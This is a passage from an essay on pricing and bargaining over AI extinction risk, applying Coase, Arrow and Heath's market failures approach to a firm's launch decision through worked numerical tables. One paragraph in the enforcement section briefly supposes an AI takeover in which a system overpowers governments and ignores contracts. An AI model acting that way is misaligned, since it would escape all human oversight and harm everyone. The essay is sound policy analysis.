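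This is the case of the laundry that couldn't afford to pay the factory, on a larger scale. Medema cites the economist Steven Shavell's view that the starting rights are unlikely to affect the outcome much if the stakes are small compared with the parties' assets. The stakes are that small when the harm is a little noise, but few people own anything worth as much as their life. A laundry short of cash could also borrow against the extra profit it would make in clean air. People can borrow against their future wages, but the most they can raise already includes those wages.

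The starting rights can matter even if everyone is equally rich, because people demand more to accept a risk than they could pay to avoid it. The next table uses the earlier example of people with lifetime wealth of about $111,000, and assumes that the firm captures the model's whole value:

| Risk of extinction | The public can buy off the firm if the model is worth less than | The firm can buy everyone's permission if the model is worth more than |
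|---|---|---|
| 1% | $75 trillion | $91 trillion |
| 2% | $139 trillion | $205 trillion |
| 5% | $283 trillion | $820 trillion |
| 10% | $431 trillion | No amount |

If a model's value falls between the two figures, whoever starts with the right gets the outcome they want. A model worth $100 trillion falls in this range at risks between about 1.1% and 1.35%. The range is narrow for small risks, so the assignment of rights would often make no difference to whether the firm launched. At a 10% risk, the assignment determines whether the firm launches any model worth more than $431 trillion.

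### What AI agents could make cheaper

Nobody could negotiate with 8.2 billion people today. If each negotiation cost $2,200 in time and fees, together they would use up the whole $18 trillion gain. But several economists expect AI agents to make bargaining far cheaper by searching, negotiating and signing contracts for people. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) is named for this prospect.

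Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, develops the idea furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. Each person would have an AI agent that knew their circumstances and preferences. If your child has asthma, your agent would quote a high price for letting a diesel truck into your street, and the truck's agent would either pay it or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a group to bargain with a factory. Krier thinks what costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

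At ten cents a person, negotiating over the AI launch would cost $820 million, which is tiny compared with the gain. Agents could also handle the huge number of transfers the deal requires.

They would do less about inequality. A reader objected in a comment on the Cosmos Institute blog, which published the essay, that contracts for everything might favour people with better agents, meaning the rich. Krier proposes vouchers so that everyone can have a decent agent. That would help people who bargain badly, but the people in the 1.5% example would still have only $5,000 each to offer. Krier recognises this limit. He notes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because they need the cash, and he calls the starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

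How much else bargaining would achieve without transaction costs depends on how those costs are defined. Medema explains that in the narrow sense they are the costs of getting together and doing the paperwork. Removing them doesn't guarantee an efficient deal, because people can still bluff and hold out. In the broad sense, they include every cost of information, so without them everyone would know everything about everyone else. Bluffing would then be impossible, and critics complain that this makes the Coase theorem true almost by definition. AI agents would clearly reduce costs in the narrow sense, but the harder problems arise when people can gain by hiding what they know or refusing to settle.

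### Holdouts

People might hold out for a bigger share of the gain, like the landowners who could block the town's park. Arrow points out that if every plot in a land deal is essential, each owner can demand the project's entire net benefit, which is why governments use compulsory purchase. In the AI bargain, each of 8.2 billion people could demand the whole $18 trillion. Faster communication would not remove their incentive to hold out.

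No market price would settle the argument. Berta and Bertrand (2014), in *Market Internalization of Externalities*, contrast Arrow's imagined markets, where people take prices as given, with Coase's bargaining, where they don't. Arrow describes two traditions in bargaining theory. One, going back to Francis Edgeworth, holds that the division of the gain is indeterminate within limits. The other, associated with John Nash, predicts that in simple cases each party gets what it would have had without a deal, plus an equal share of the gain.

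An equal division of $18 trillion among 8.2 billion parties would give each of them, including the firm, about $2,200. A firm that had already spent billions of dollars on the model would lose nearly all of that money. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once one side has paid for something that is valuable only if the deal goes through, the others can offer it very little.

Recent experiments suggest that AI agents won't solve the problem. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play buyers and sellers. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. No seller did so without a contract, or when the buyer had an option to buy at $15,000 but could let it lapse and make a lower offer. When the buyer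 could not make a new offer, sellers adapted the product in all 288 games.

People behaved differently in an earlier laboratory experiment with a similar game. With the renegotiable option, 67% of pairs went ahead with the investment, compared with 42% without a contract. The agents took full advantage of each other's weak positions and expected the same in return. If agents like these negotiated over AI safety, a firm that paid for the extra testing before it had a binding contract might recover almost none of the $1 trillion.

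Some bargains have no stable division at all. In another of Arrow's examples, one person working alone produces 1 unit, two together produce 4, and three produce 5. The most the three can produce is 5, but any two of them can leave and make 4, so each pair needs at least 4 to stay. The three pairs' shares must then add up to at least 12, which counts each person twice, so the group needs at least 6. Since it has only 5, some pair does better by leaving, however the 5 is divided.

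Medema describes a similar case with two polluters and one victim, which arises when the polluters hold the right to pollute and can gain by merging. Two AI firms could plausibly be in this situation. Costless bargaining makes the instability worse because the parties can keep making new deals forever. Coase replied that they would eventually see that this was futile, or would sign binding contracts with penalties for leaving. The second answer seems better, but it requires someone to enforce the penalties.

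### Hidden demands

People can also exaggerate how much compensation they need. Suppose that half the world would accept the 1% risk for $6,000 and the other half would need $14,000. If the firm could tell them apart, compensating everyone would cost $82 trillion, which is less than the $100 trillion the model is worth. But if anyone who asks for $14,000 gets it, everyone will ask for it. Compensation would then cost $115 trillion, more than the model is worth, and the deal would collapse even though everyone may know that a good deal exists.

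A person who exaggerates in a small group risks losing the deal, but among billions of people, one person's claim has almost no effect on whether it goes through. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a general version of this result. If everyone has to agree, and each person's valuation is private and unrelated to anyone else's, the chance of reaching a worthwhile agreement falls toward zero as the group grows. Their proof applies to any negotiating procedure, so a faster one would not solve the problem.

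Krier suggests that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each member privately states the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single offer. Everyone receives the same price, so a member gains nothing by overstating their minimum. But everyone in the example would accept a single price only if it were at least $14,000, which makes the deal unaffordable again. The club could solve this by overruling its most demanding members, but those members would then face the risk without having agreed to it.

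Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim. A homeowner who says their house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would pay tax on that valuation. This cleverly discourages people from exaggerating the value of their houses, but applied to the AI launch, it would charge them for not wanting to die. At a tax rate of 1% a year, an American whose honest price was $100,000 would owe $1,000 a year, and a person who would refuse any sum couldn't state a price.

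A more promising reply to Mailath and Postlewaite is that people's valuations are related, because people who hear the same scientific evidence tend to have similar fears. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) shows that in this case a large group can reach an efficient decision even though everyone has a veto. In the simplest version, people who say that a polluting plant would harm them receive money only if everybody else says so too. People who wouldn't be harmed think this is unlikely, so they have little reason to lie.

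Fears about AI are probably related in this way. But under Pesendorfer's scheme, a person who really is harmed nearly always gets nothing and very rarely gets a huge sum. That is fair compensation only for someone who doesn't mind gambling, and most people who object to a 1% chance of extinction presumably do mind.

### Promises that depend on survival

Bargaining over a risk involves promises about what happens later. Arrow shows that, in principle, people can trade risks through contingent contracts, such as insurance policies, which pay out only if a specified event happens. The parties don't have to agree on how likely the event is, and may even trade because they disagree.

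Suppose a founder thinks there is a 0.01% chance that AI will end humanity within a year, and a critic thinks it is 10%. The founder gives the critic $1,000 today, and the critic promises to repay $1,050 in a year if humanity is still here. The founder expects to get back nearly $1,050, and the critic expects to repay $945 on average. If we ignore ordinary interest, both expect to gain from the bet, but it doesn't make anybody safer.

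The money has to move in that order because of a condition that Arrow takes from the economist Roy Radner. Two parties can't make a contract depend on an event unless both will know, when the contract is carried out, whether the event has happened. After an extinction, nobody would be left to know, pay or collect, so a promise by the firm to pay everyone on Earth $1 billion if humanity died out would cost it nothing and be worth nothing. A payment that depends on humanity surviving meets Radner's condition, because the parties could easily check that it had.

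Radner's condition also affects promises about safety. Suppose the firm agrees to stop training if its tests detect dangerous behaviour. If only the firm can see the results, the public won't know when the agreement requires it to stop. Cheaper inspection would make this contract possible, and AI agents that could examine a firm's tests without revealing its secrets might help a lot. But the parties still couldn't make payments depend on the true probability of extinction, because a successful launch doesn't reveal whether the risk had been 1% or one in a million.

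Unanimous consent is also less reassuring when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose half of humanity thinks the risk is 2% and expects to gain $30,000 each from the model, while the other half thinks the risk is 0.1% and expects to gain only $2,000 each. Everyone agrees to the launch, since the first group values the risk at $20,000 and the second at $1,000. The deal is efficient by Arrow's standard, which uses each person's own probabilities. But if the first group is right about the risk and the second is right about the benefits, everyone has accepted a $20,000 risk for a $2,000 gain. Lower bargaining costs would help here only if they also led people to share evidence and correct their mistakes.

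### Trustees for the unborn

People who don't exist yet can't bargain, even if bargaining is costless. Critics have long said that the Coase theorem ignores future generations. According to Medema, its defenders answer that if rights are fully specified, nobody can change them without compensating their holders. This answer assumes that future people already hold a right, and somebody would still have to exercise it for them.

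Trustees are the obvious way to represent the unborn, but their job would be harder to define and enforce than that of a child's trustee. A child's trustee can ask what is good for the child, and the child can sue later if the trustee betrays them. Trustees for the unborn would have no fixed set of clients, because the launch affects which people are born and whether anyone is. If they settled for too little and humanity died out, no future person would exist to hold them to account.

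The trustees' demands would depend almost entirely on their instructions. Suppose one future person would be born for each person alive today, and the model's benefits would not last until then. If the trustees must treat a life that never begins as a loss of $1 million, they will demand another $82 trillion at a 1% risk of extinction. The living have only $18 trillion to spare, so there is no deal. If the trustees may treat such a life as no loss, they have no reason to ask for anything, and the launch goes ahead even though the risk, the number of future people and the value of the model are the same.

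Whoever writes the trustees' instructions has therefore already decided what the living owe to people who might never exist. Bargaining can't settle that question, because the trustees need the answer before they can make or refuse an offer. Even if the terms were generous, the trustees could pass the money on only to people who were born, so all the compensation for a risk of extinction would go to generations that had escaped it.

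### Enforcing the bargain

The deals in this section also need someone to enforce them, because costless bargaining doesn't stop people from breaking their word when they gain by it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the demand for one another's products. These firms are in a prisoner's dilemma that costless bargaining wouldn't solve. An agreement among AI firms to slow down could have the same weakness. AI agents can draft such contracts, but as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes, human societies often rely on an outside authority to make people keep them.

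For AI, the lack of a reliable authority may be a deeper obstacle than the cost of bargaining. Property rights are weak over long periods because states collapse and owners lose the property those states protected. An AI takeover would be an extreme case, since a system that could overpower every government would not need to honour contracts and could take what it wanted. On this argument, haggling and even ignorance about which systems are dangerous are more manageable problems, so the priority is to make existing rights more secure, perhaps by putting legal limits on AI, making governments harder to overthrow, or having AI capabilities grow more gradually.

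The argument is persuasive about any compensation the firm promises to pay later. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that people survive the launch but no court can make the firm pay. A promise of $10,000 is then worth only $8,000 to them, so they would want a promise of $12,500, plus compensation for the danger of living under a power that answers to nobody. Krier discusses a similar problem with governments, which can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later because no one above them can enforce the promise. A firm whose AI could defeat the state would be in the same position. Paying people in advance would avoid the problem, but the firm doesn't have the money until the model succeeds.

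Krier leaves catastrophic risks to the state, not to bargaining. Someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and a discovery that let one person threaten civilisation is, in Krier's words, "not an externality to be bargained over". The state would forbid such things and enforce the contracts that agents make about everything else.

Most of Krier's examples are deliberate attacks, whereas the firm in the running example means no harm and is willing to negotiate. But Krier also wants the state to prohibit actions that create risks of catastrophe too great to price, and a 1% chance of killing everyone surely qualifies. The state would then forbid a launch that, on the figures used here, people would agree to under costless bargaining. Krier doesn't say how small a risk has to be before people may trade it, and bargaining can't settle that, because people have to know what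 they are allowed to sell before they can agree on a price.

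## What an imagined ideal market tells an AI firm it may do

No government charges AI firms for the risk of extinction, and nobody can bargain with 8.2 billion people. Managers at an AI firm still have to decide whether to launch a system. Under one theory of business ethics, they should imagine a market whose failures the law has corrected, and do only what would be allowed and profitable there.

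### Why firms may seek profit, and where the permission ends

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath starts from the fact that competition breaks ordinary moral rules. A petrol station owner who cuts prices takes customers from the station across the road. The owner would hate to be treated the same way, so price-cutting looks wrong by the golden rule.

Heath answers that price wars hurt sellers but help almost everyone else. Buyers pay less, and prices come to reflect how scarce things are, so people waste fewer resources. To get these benefits, society lets businesses ignore some everyday obligations. A manager may think only about profit, but the manager's methods have to be consistent with the reason society allows profit-seeking.

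Making a product better or cheaper meets this condition, but shifting its costs onto other people doesn't. Heath gives the example of paprika makers in Hungary in 1994, who added ground-up old paint, much of it leaded, to improve the spice's colour. Once some firms did this, others had to follow or lose sales, and officials had to destroy all the paprika in the shops. That was a case of hidden information, but Heath thinks pollution and threats to safety work the same way. A firm that imposes them can charge less than its product really costs, which pressures its rivals to do the same. In the running example, the AI firm saves $1 trillion by skipping a test that would spare everyone else $41 trillion of risk.

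Under this theory, which Heath calls the market failures approach, firms must not profit by exploiting the failures that make markets inefficient. According to Rauterberg (2016), Heath accepts much of the view that managers should serve shareholders but strongly criticises how people apply it.

The duty goes beyond the law because, in Heath's words, "the law is a blunt instrument". Regulators can't foresee every harmful strategy, and sometimes a rule would cost more to enforce than it would save. Heath therefore asks firms to follow the spirit of the rules as well as the letter, and not to copy rivals who cheat. He also asks them not to oppose new rules that would correct a market failure, such as the ban on leaded petrol, which the oil industry fought. These duties matter a great deal for AI because much of the relevant law doesn't exist yet.

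On the rights view, a firm that endangers people wrongs each of them. For Heath, the main problem is that the firm claims permission to pursue profit when the justification for that permission no longer applies. A launch can be wrong on both views, but on Heath's that depends on whether it is inefficient.

Hasko von Kriegstein gives the approach a more practical form in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (2016). He argues, roughly, that managers should behave as if they were complying with an ideal regulatory regime that made markets efficient. He also argues that this duty falls first on shareholders and that managers inherit it as their agents. If so, an AI firm's investors have no right to demand a launch that the ideal regime would forbid.

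### Charging the project for its risk

For an AI launch, this suggests a procedure that a firm could carry out itself:

1. Estimate how much the launch would add to the probability of a catastrophe.
2. Put a value on the harm to people outside the firm.
3. Multiply the two, and enter the result in the project's accounts as if the firm had to pay it.
4. Launch only if the project still pays, and only if it wouldn't pay better after more safety work.

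The charge is internal, so the firm pays no one. Some companies already do something similar with carbon by including a price for emissions when they compare investments.

The procedure depends on which ideal regime the firm imagines. One regime charges the firm only for the harm, and the firm has to cover that charge from the $10 trillion it expects to earn. A second also pays the firm for the benefits it provides to others, so the whole $100 trillion counts. A third is the costless bargain, in which everyone has to agree. The last prohibits imposing any serious risk of death, with one of the usual limits on that risk, from one in a million to one in 10,000.

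Here are the verdicts on a launch that goes ahead without further testing:

| Imagined regime | 0.001% risk | 1% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for harm only | Launch | Stop | Stop |
| Charge for harm, payment for benefits | Launch | Launch | Stop |
| Unanimous agreement | Launch, unless someone refuses any sum | Launch, unless someone refuses any sum | Stop |
| Prohibition on serious risk | Launch if the limit is 1 in 100,000, stop if it is 1 in a million | Stop | Stop |

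All four regimes forbid the launch at 5%. At 0.001% they would mostly allow it, though a strict limit or one determined objector would prevent it. They differ most at 1%, where the first and last forbid a launch that the other two could allow.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the firm has other options besides launching now and giving up. Suppose that every round of testing and repair costs $1 trillion and halves the remaining risk. The firm should keep going until another round costs more than it saves:

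| Rounds | Remaining risk | Internal charge | Cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $82.0 trillion | $0 | $82.0 trillion |
| 3 | 0.125% | $10.3 trillion | $3 trillion | $13.3 trillion |
| 5 | 0.031% | $2.6 trillion | $5 trillion | $7.6 trillion |
| 6 | 0.016% | $1.3 trillion | $6 trillion | $7.3 trillion |
| 7 | 0.008% | $0.6 trillion | $7 trillion | $7.6 trillion |

The total is lowest after six rounds. A firm charged only for the harm could then launch and keep about $2.7 trillion. A firm also paid for the benefits would do the same six rounds, because the payment hardly affects how much testing is worthwhile. So under either regime, a firm that can still make the model safer at this price should not launch at a 1% risk. The risk left after six rounds is about 1 in 6,400, which is too high for even the loosest of the usual limits, but a seventh round would cut it to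 1 in 12,800.

If testing stops working while the risk is still 1%, the regimes give different results again. That could easily happen, since nobody knows whether a trillion dollars of safety work would halve the risk once, let alone six times.

### When the firm doesn't know the probability

The first step of the procedure is the hardest. A firm's tests might support only a vague conclusion, such as that the risk of a catastrophe is low.

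A firm needs a numerical estimate of the risk to calculate the charge, because someone might reasonably call a risk of either 0.001% or 1% "low". The charge is $82 billion at 0.001% and $82 trillion at 1%.

Doubt about the tests matters even more. Suppose a firm's tests indicate a risk of 0.001%, but the true risk is 5% if the tests have missed something important. Under a charge for harm alone, the firm should launch only if it is at least 97.6% sure that the tests work. If the benefits count in full, it needs to be only about 76% sure. In both cases, the decision depends almost entirely on how much the firm trusts its tests.

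The risk might also be low only because the model isn't capable enough to do more harm. In that case, the firm needs a new estimate when a more capable model arrives, and it can't assume that the methods used for the old estimate will detect the new model's faults.

Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object more generally that the approach requires firms to act on information they can't have. Suppose a factory dumps waste into a river and sells its products to people who live downstream. The efficient amount of pollution may not be zero, because the customers might accept some pollution in return for lower prices. To find that amount, the factory would have to know how every customer weighs clean water against money. A perfect market would reveal this through prices, but the duty is supposed to apply when markets are imperfect.

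To decide whether to launch an AI system, a firm only needs to know which side of a threshold its risk is on, not the exact efficient amount of risk. With a charge for harm only, the threshold is about 0.12%. A firm that estimates a risk of 0.001% would therefore be right to launch even if the true risk were 100 times higher, and one that estimates 5% would be right to stop even if the true risk were 40 times lower. Those margins would be generous in most engineering, but perhaps not in AI, where informed people's estimates differ by even more.

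Endörfer and Larue also question Heath's idea that ethics should take over where the law fails. They argue that if regulators can't correct a market failure because nobody has the necessary information, well-meaning managers can't correct it either. This is a good objection when the firm and the regulator are equally ignorant, but an AI firm usually knows more about its own models than any official does.

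An ideal regulator would have all the firm's test results. If managers should act as if they were under one, they should probably show those results to people with no stake in the launch. They should also worry about their own bias, because they would be estimating the risk and would earn money if the estimate came out low. Heath says that managers are usually best placed to judge whether a profit comes from a real saving or from a cost pushed onto others. That may be true of managers who know their factory is dumping waste, but it puts too much trust in managers deciding whether their own firm's model could kill everyone.

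### When rivals ignore the ideal

An ideal regime would bind every firm. If only one firm charges itself for the risk, its restraint might not make the world safer and could even do harm.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the general problem in 1956 in their theory of the second best. An efficient market has to meet many conditions. If one fails, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily make the economy more efficient, because two failures may partly offset each other.

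In the 1% launch, for example, the firm doesn't pay for the harm it risks, which makes it too eager to launch, and it isn't paid for most of the benefits, which makes it too reluctant. A charge for harm corrects only the first failure. If more testing is impossible, the charge prevents a launch with an expected net benefit of about $18 trillion, so by the Kaldor–Hicks test the world would have been better off with both failures left uncorrected. At 5%, the benefits the firm isn't paid for are much too small to offset the harm, so the charge improves the decision.

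*The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (Steinberg, 2017) uses the theory against Heath. Real markets don't meet the conditions for perfect competition, and meeting as many of the remaining conditions as possible doesn't give the most efficient result. Steinberg concludes that Heath's approach can't provide any substantive ethical guidance.

Reckless rivals make the objection more pressing. Suppose a careful firm has a model with a 0.5% risk of causing extinction, and a rival has one with a 2% risk. How much the careful firm adds to the danger depends on what the rival does:

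| What the rival does | Total risk if the careful firm stays out | Total risk if it launches | Internal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launches | 0% | 0.5% | $41 trillion |
| Launches whatever happens | 2% | 2.49% | About $40 trillion |
| Launches only if the careful firm doesn't | 2% | 0.5% | A credit of $123 trillion |

In the third case, launching makes the world safer. A firm that stayed out because an ideal regime would have stopped it would leave everyone with four times the risk. The firm can't be sure which case it is in. If the rival will certainly launch when the careful firm stays out, the careful firm's launch lowers the total risk as long as it has at least a one-in-four chance of keeping the rival's model off the market.

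This calculation suits a firm that already wants to launch. Like the players in Tan's racing model, each firm can believe it is the safer one. If both do, both will launch and the risk will be 2.49%.

Heath has several replies to the second-best problem, which he raises himself in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*. He uses it there against people who think that the efficiency of perfect markets frees businesses from morality. Real markets are imperfect, so nobody can assume that seeking profit in them promotes efficiency. Heath quotes Arrow's similar warning that the usual efficiency arguments for maximising profit don't apply when their conditions fail. A firm therefore can't easily use Steinberg's objection as an excuse, because if the second-best problem removes Heath's reason for restraint, it also removes his reason for letting firms put profit first.

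Heath's 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* offers another reply, which sets aside the efficiency of the whole economy. According to Endörfer and Larue, Heath points out that every voluntary exchange makes both sides better off, and he treats the rules against exploiting market failures as rules of thumb. They object that this standard is too weak. A monopolist who overcharges customers still leaves them better off than if they had bought nothing, and an exchange that benefits buyer and seller can seriously harm a third party.

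Their objection is especially strong for AI. A launch might consist of a billion sales, each good for both the firm and the customer. The risk of extinction doesn't appear as a loss in any single sale, because it falls almost entirely on people outside that sale. A manager who looked only at the individual sales would see nothing wrong with the launch, however high the risk.

It makes more sense to treat the rules as a default and require evidence for departing from them. The theory of the second best shows only that restraint might backfire. Before abandoning restraint, the careful firm should show that it would backfire, which requires good reasons to think that the rival is about to launch, that the rival's model is more dangerous, and that the firm's own launch would stop the rival rather than hurry it along. Outsiders should check all three claims, since the firm is likely to be biased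 about each.

Heath thinks a rival's misconduct doesn't cancel a firm's own obligations, but at most excuses the firm for not meeting them. Surgeons don't lose their jobs for refusing to perform unnecessary operations when another surgeon does, but an athlete who won't take steroids may lose to those who do. Heath thinks managers deserve some sympathy because they face competitive pressure like the athlete's, and he admits that competition would probably prevent any company from following all his rules in the near term.

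The excuse seems weak when a manager protects a company by endangering everyone alive. But a firm that really was in the third row of the table wouldn't need an excuse. It would be claiming that its launch reduced the risk, and it is hard to see how a theory based on efficiency could forbid such a launch. The launch might still be objectionable on the rights view, because other people's willingness to endanger me doesn't obviously entitle the firm to endanger me too, even with a less dangerous model.

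### Whether the losers have to be paid

Heath usually describes the purpose of markets as Pareto efficiency, which he likes because some people gain without others losing. The internal charge is instead based on comparing total gains with total losses, as in the Kaldor–Hicks test, and the people who lose receive no payment.

At a 1% risk, whether the firm may launch can depend on whether efficiency is understood in the Kaldor–Hicks or the Pareto sense. In the earlier bargain, half the world gained only $2,000 each from the model and bore a risk they each valued at $10,000. If the firm counts all the benefits, the launch passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, even though it leaves these 4.1 billion people $8,000 worse off each. For the launch to be a Pareto improvement, someone would have to give them about $33 trillion, which is more than the firm could earn. A manager using the Pareto test would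 therefore have to stop unless the people who gained most agreed to pay, while one using the Kaldor–Hicks test could launch without that payment.

Compensating everyone is much cheaper if the risk is 0.001%. A person who gained nothing from the model would still bear a risk valued at $10, so a strict Paretian couldn't approve the launch without compensation. But the firm could pay everyone on Earth $10 for a total of $82 billion, less than 1% of what it expects to earn. If it took the Pareto standard seriously, it would pay people this money instead of only recording it as an internal charge.

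The Pareto standard also makes it hard to rule outcomes out. Endörfer and Larue give the example of a person who finds a lost bicycle that is worth $40 to the finder and $50 to its owner. Both would gain if the owner bought it back for $45, but the finder doesn't know whose it is, so the deal can't happen. Given what people know, the outcome is "constrained efficient", meaning that no available trade would improve it.

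By that weaker standard, a launch with a 5% risk can also be efficient. The public would pay the firm more than $10 trillion not to launch, but 8.2 billion people can't organise the payment. An approach that accepted constrained efficiency would therefore approve the launch because of the same obstacles to bargaining that made the risk an external cost. Heath needs the more demanding standard, which assumes there are no such obstacles, but Endörfer and Larue say nobody can apply it.

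According to Endörfer and Larue, Heath expects markets to produce results that are only "by-and-large Pareto improving". That expectation is reasonable for ordinary business. A new supermarket may hurt some shopkeepers, but they also gain from thousands of other changes, and over a lifetime most people probably come out ahead. After an extinction, no later changes can make up for the loss. The argument is stronger for risks so small that people will almost certainly survive to enjoy the benefits, and it weakens as the risk grows.

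In *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach*, Cohen and Peterson (2019) claim that Heath misdescribes his own argument. They argue that markets are good because they satisfy people's preferences, so the case for markets depends on their consequences. That case therefore has to be weighed against other moral considerations and can't be almost the whole of business ethics. If they are right, a firm that passes the internal charge has shown that its launch would do more good than harm, but it still has to answer people who say it has no right to risk their lives.

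Endörfer and Larue would keep Heath's aim of justifying markets to each person but drop the search for an efficient outcome. Firms could make any deal that benefited both sides, as long as they didn't discriminate unfairly or exploit market failures that would foreseeably do severe harm to third parties. A steel mill could expose its workers to a harmless level of air pollution if it offered them good jobs. The constraint covers harms that a firm knew or should have known about, so an AI firm couldn't escape it by failing to run tests.

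Endörfer and Larue call this proposal schematic. It resembles the prohibition in the table and almost certainly rules out the launches at 5% and 1%. At 0.001%, the answer depends on whether a one-in-100,000 chance of death is a severe burden, and on whether the people who bear it get enough in return. Under this constraint, the firm doesn't have to price everyone's life, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much, because Endörfer and Larue don't suggest a number.

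### A price, a licence or a ban

Heath's duty not to oppose corrective rules could matter more than the internal charge, because one firm's restraint may achieve little. A firm that charges itself $82 trillion gives up the launch, but a rival may launch instead. A law that restrains every firm avoids this problem, at least within the country that passes it.

Several proposals discussed earlier fit one of the imagined regimes. Trout's fee for training runs is a price. Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage scheme, with limited testing followed by approval or withdrawal, is a licence. Häggström's demand that companies stop until the public has consented is a ban that voters could lift.

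Under a licence, the firm may proceed once officials approve, and it doesn't pay more for a more dangerous model. Officials could demand its test results before approving, which would make it harder for the firm to claim without evidence that its model was safer than its rivals'.

But officials can't grant or refuse a licence until they decide how much risk is too much, and the limit differs across the four regimes. They will permit a 1% risk in the running example if they compare total benefits with total harm, but they will block any risk above one in 10,000 if they apply the limits that regulators use for other dangers.

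A compulsory waiting period before each launch would be closer to a speed limit. Suppose it delayed the model in the running example, and all its benefits, by 90 days. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay would cost the world about $740 billion. It would be worth that if it reduced the probability of extinction by at least 0.009 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000. That seems a modest reduction to expect from three months of extra testing, but if developers learned nothing in that time, the delay would be a pure loss.

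Safety rules can also protect established companies from competition, and under Heath's approach, exploiting market power is another way of profiting from a market failure. Suppose a licence required evaluations costing $50 million per model. A firm that expects to earn $10 trillion could easily afford this, but it could ruin a small company whose model couldn't hurt anyone. An ideal regulator would therefore make the requirements depend on how dangerous a model might be, and a large firm that supported the rules for Heath's reasons would have to accept an exemption for smaller competitors with harmless models.
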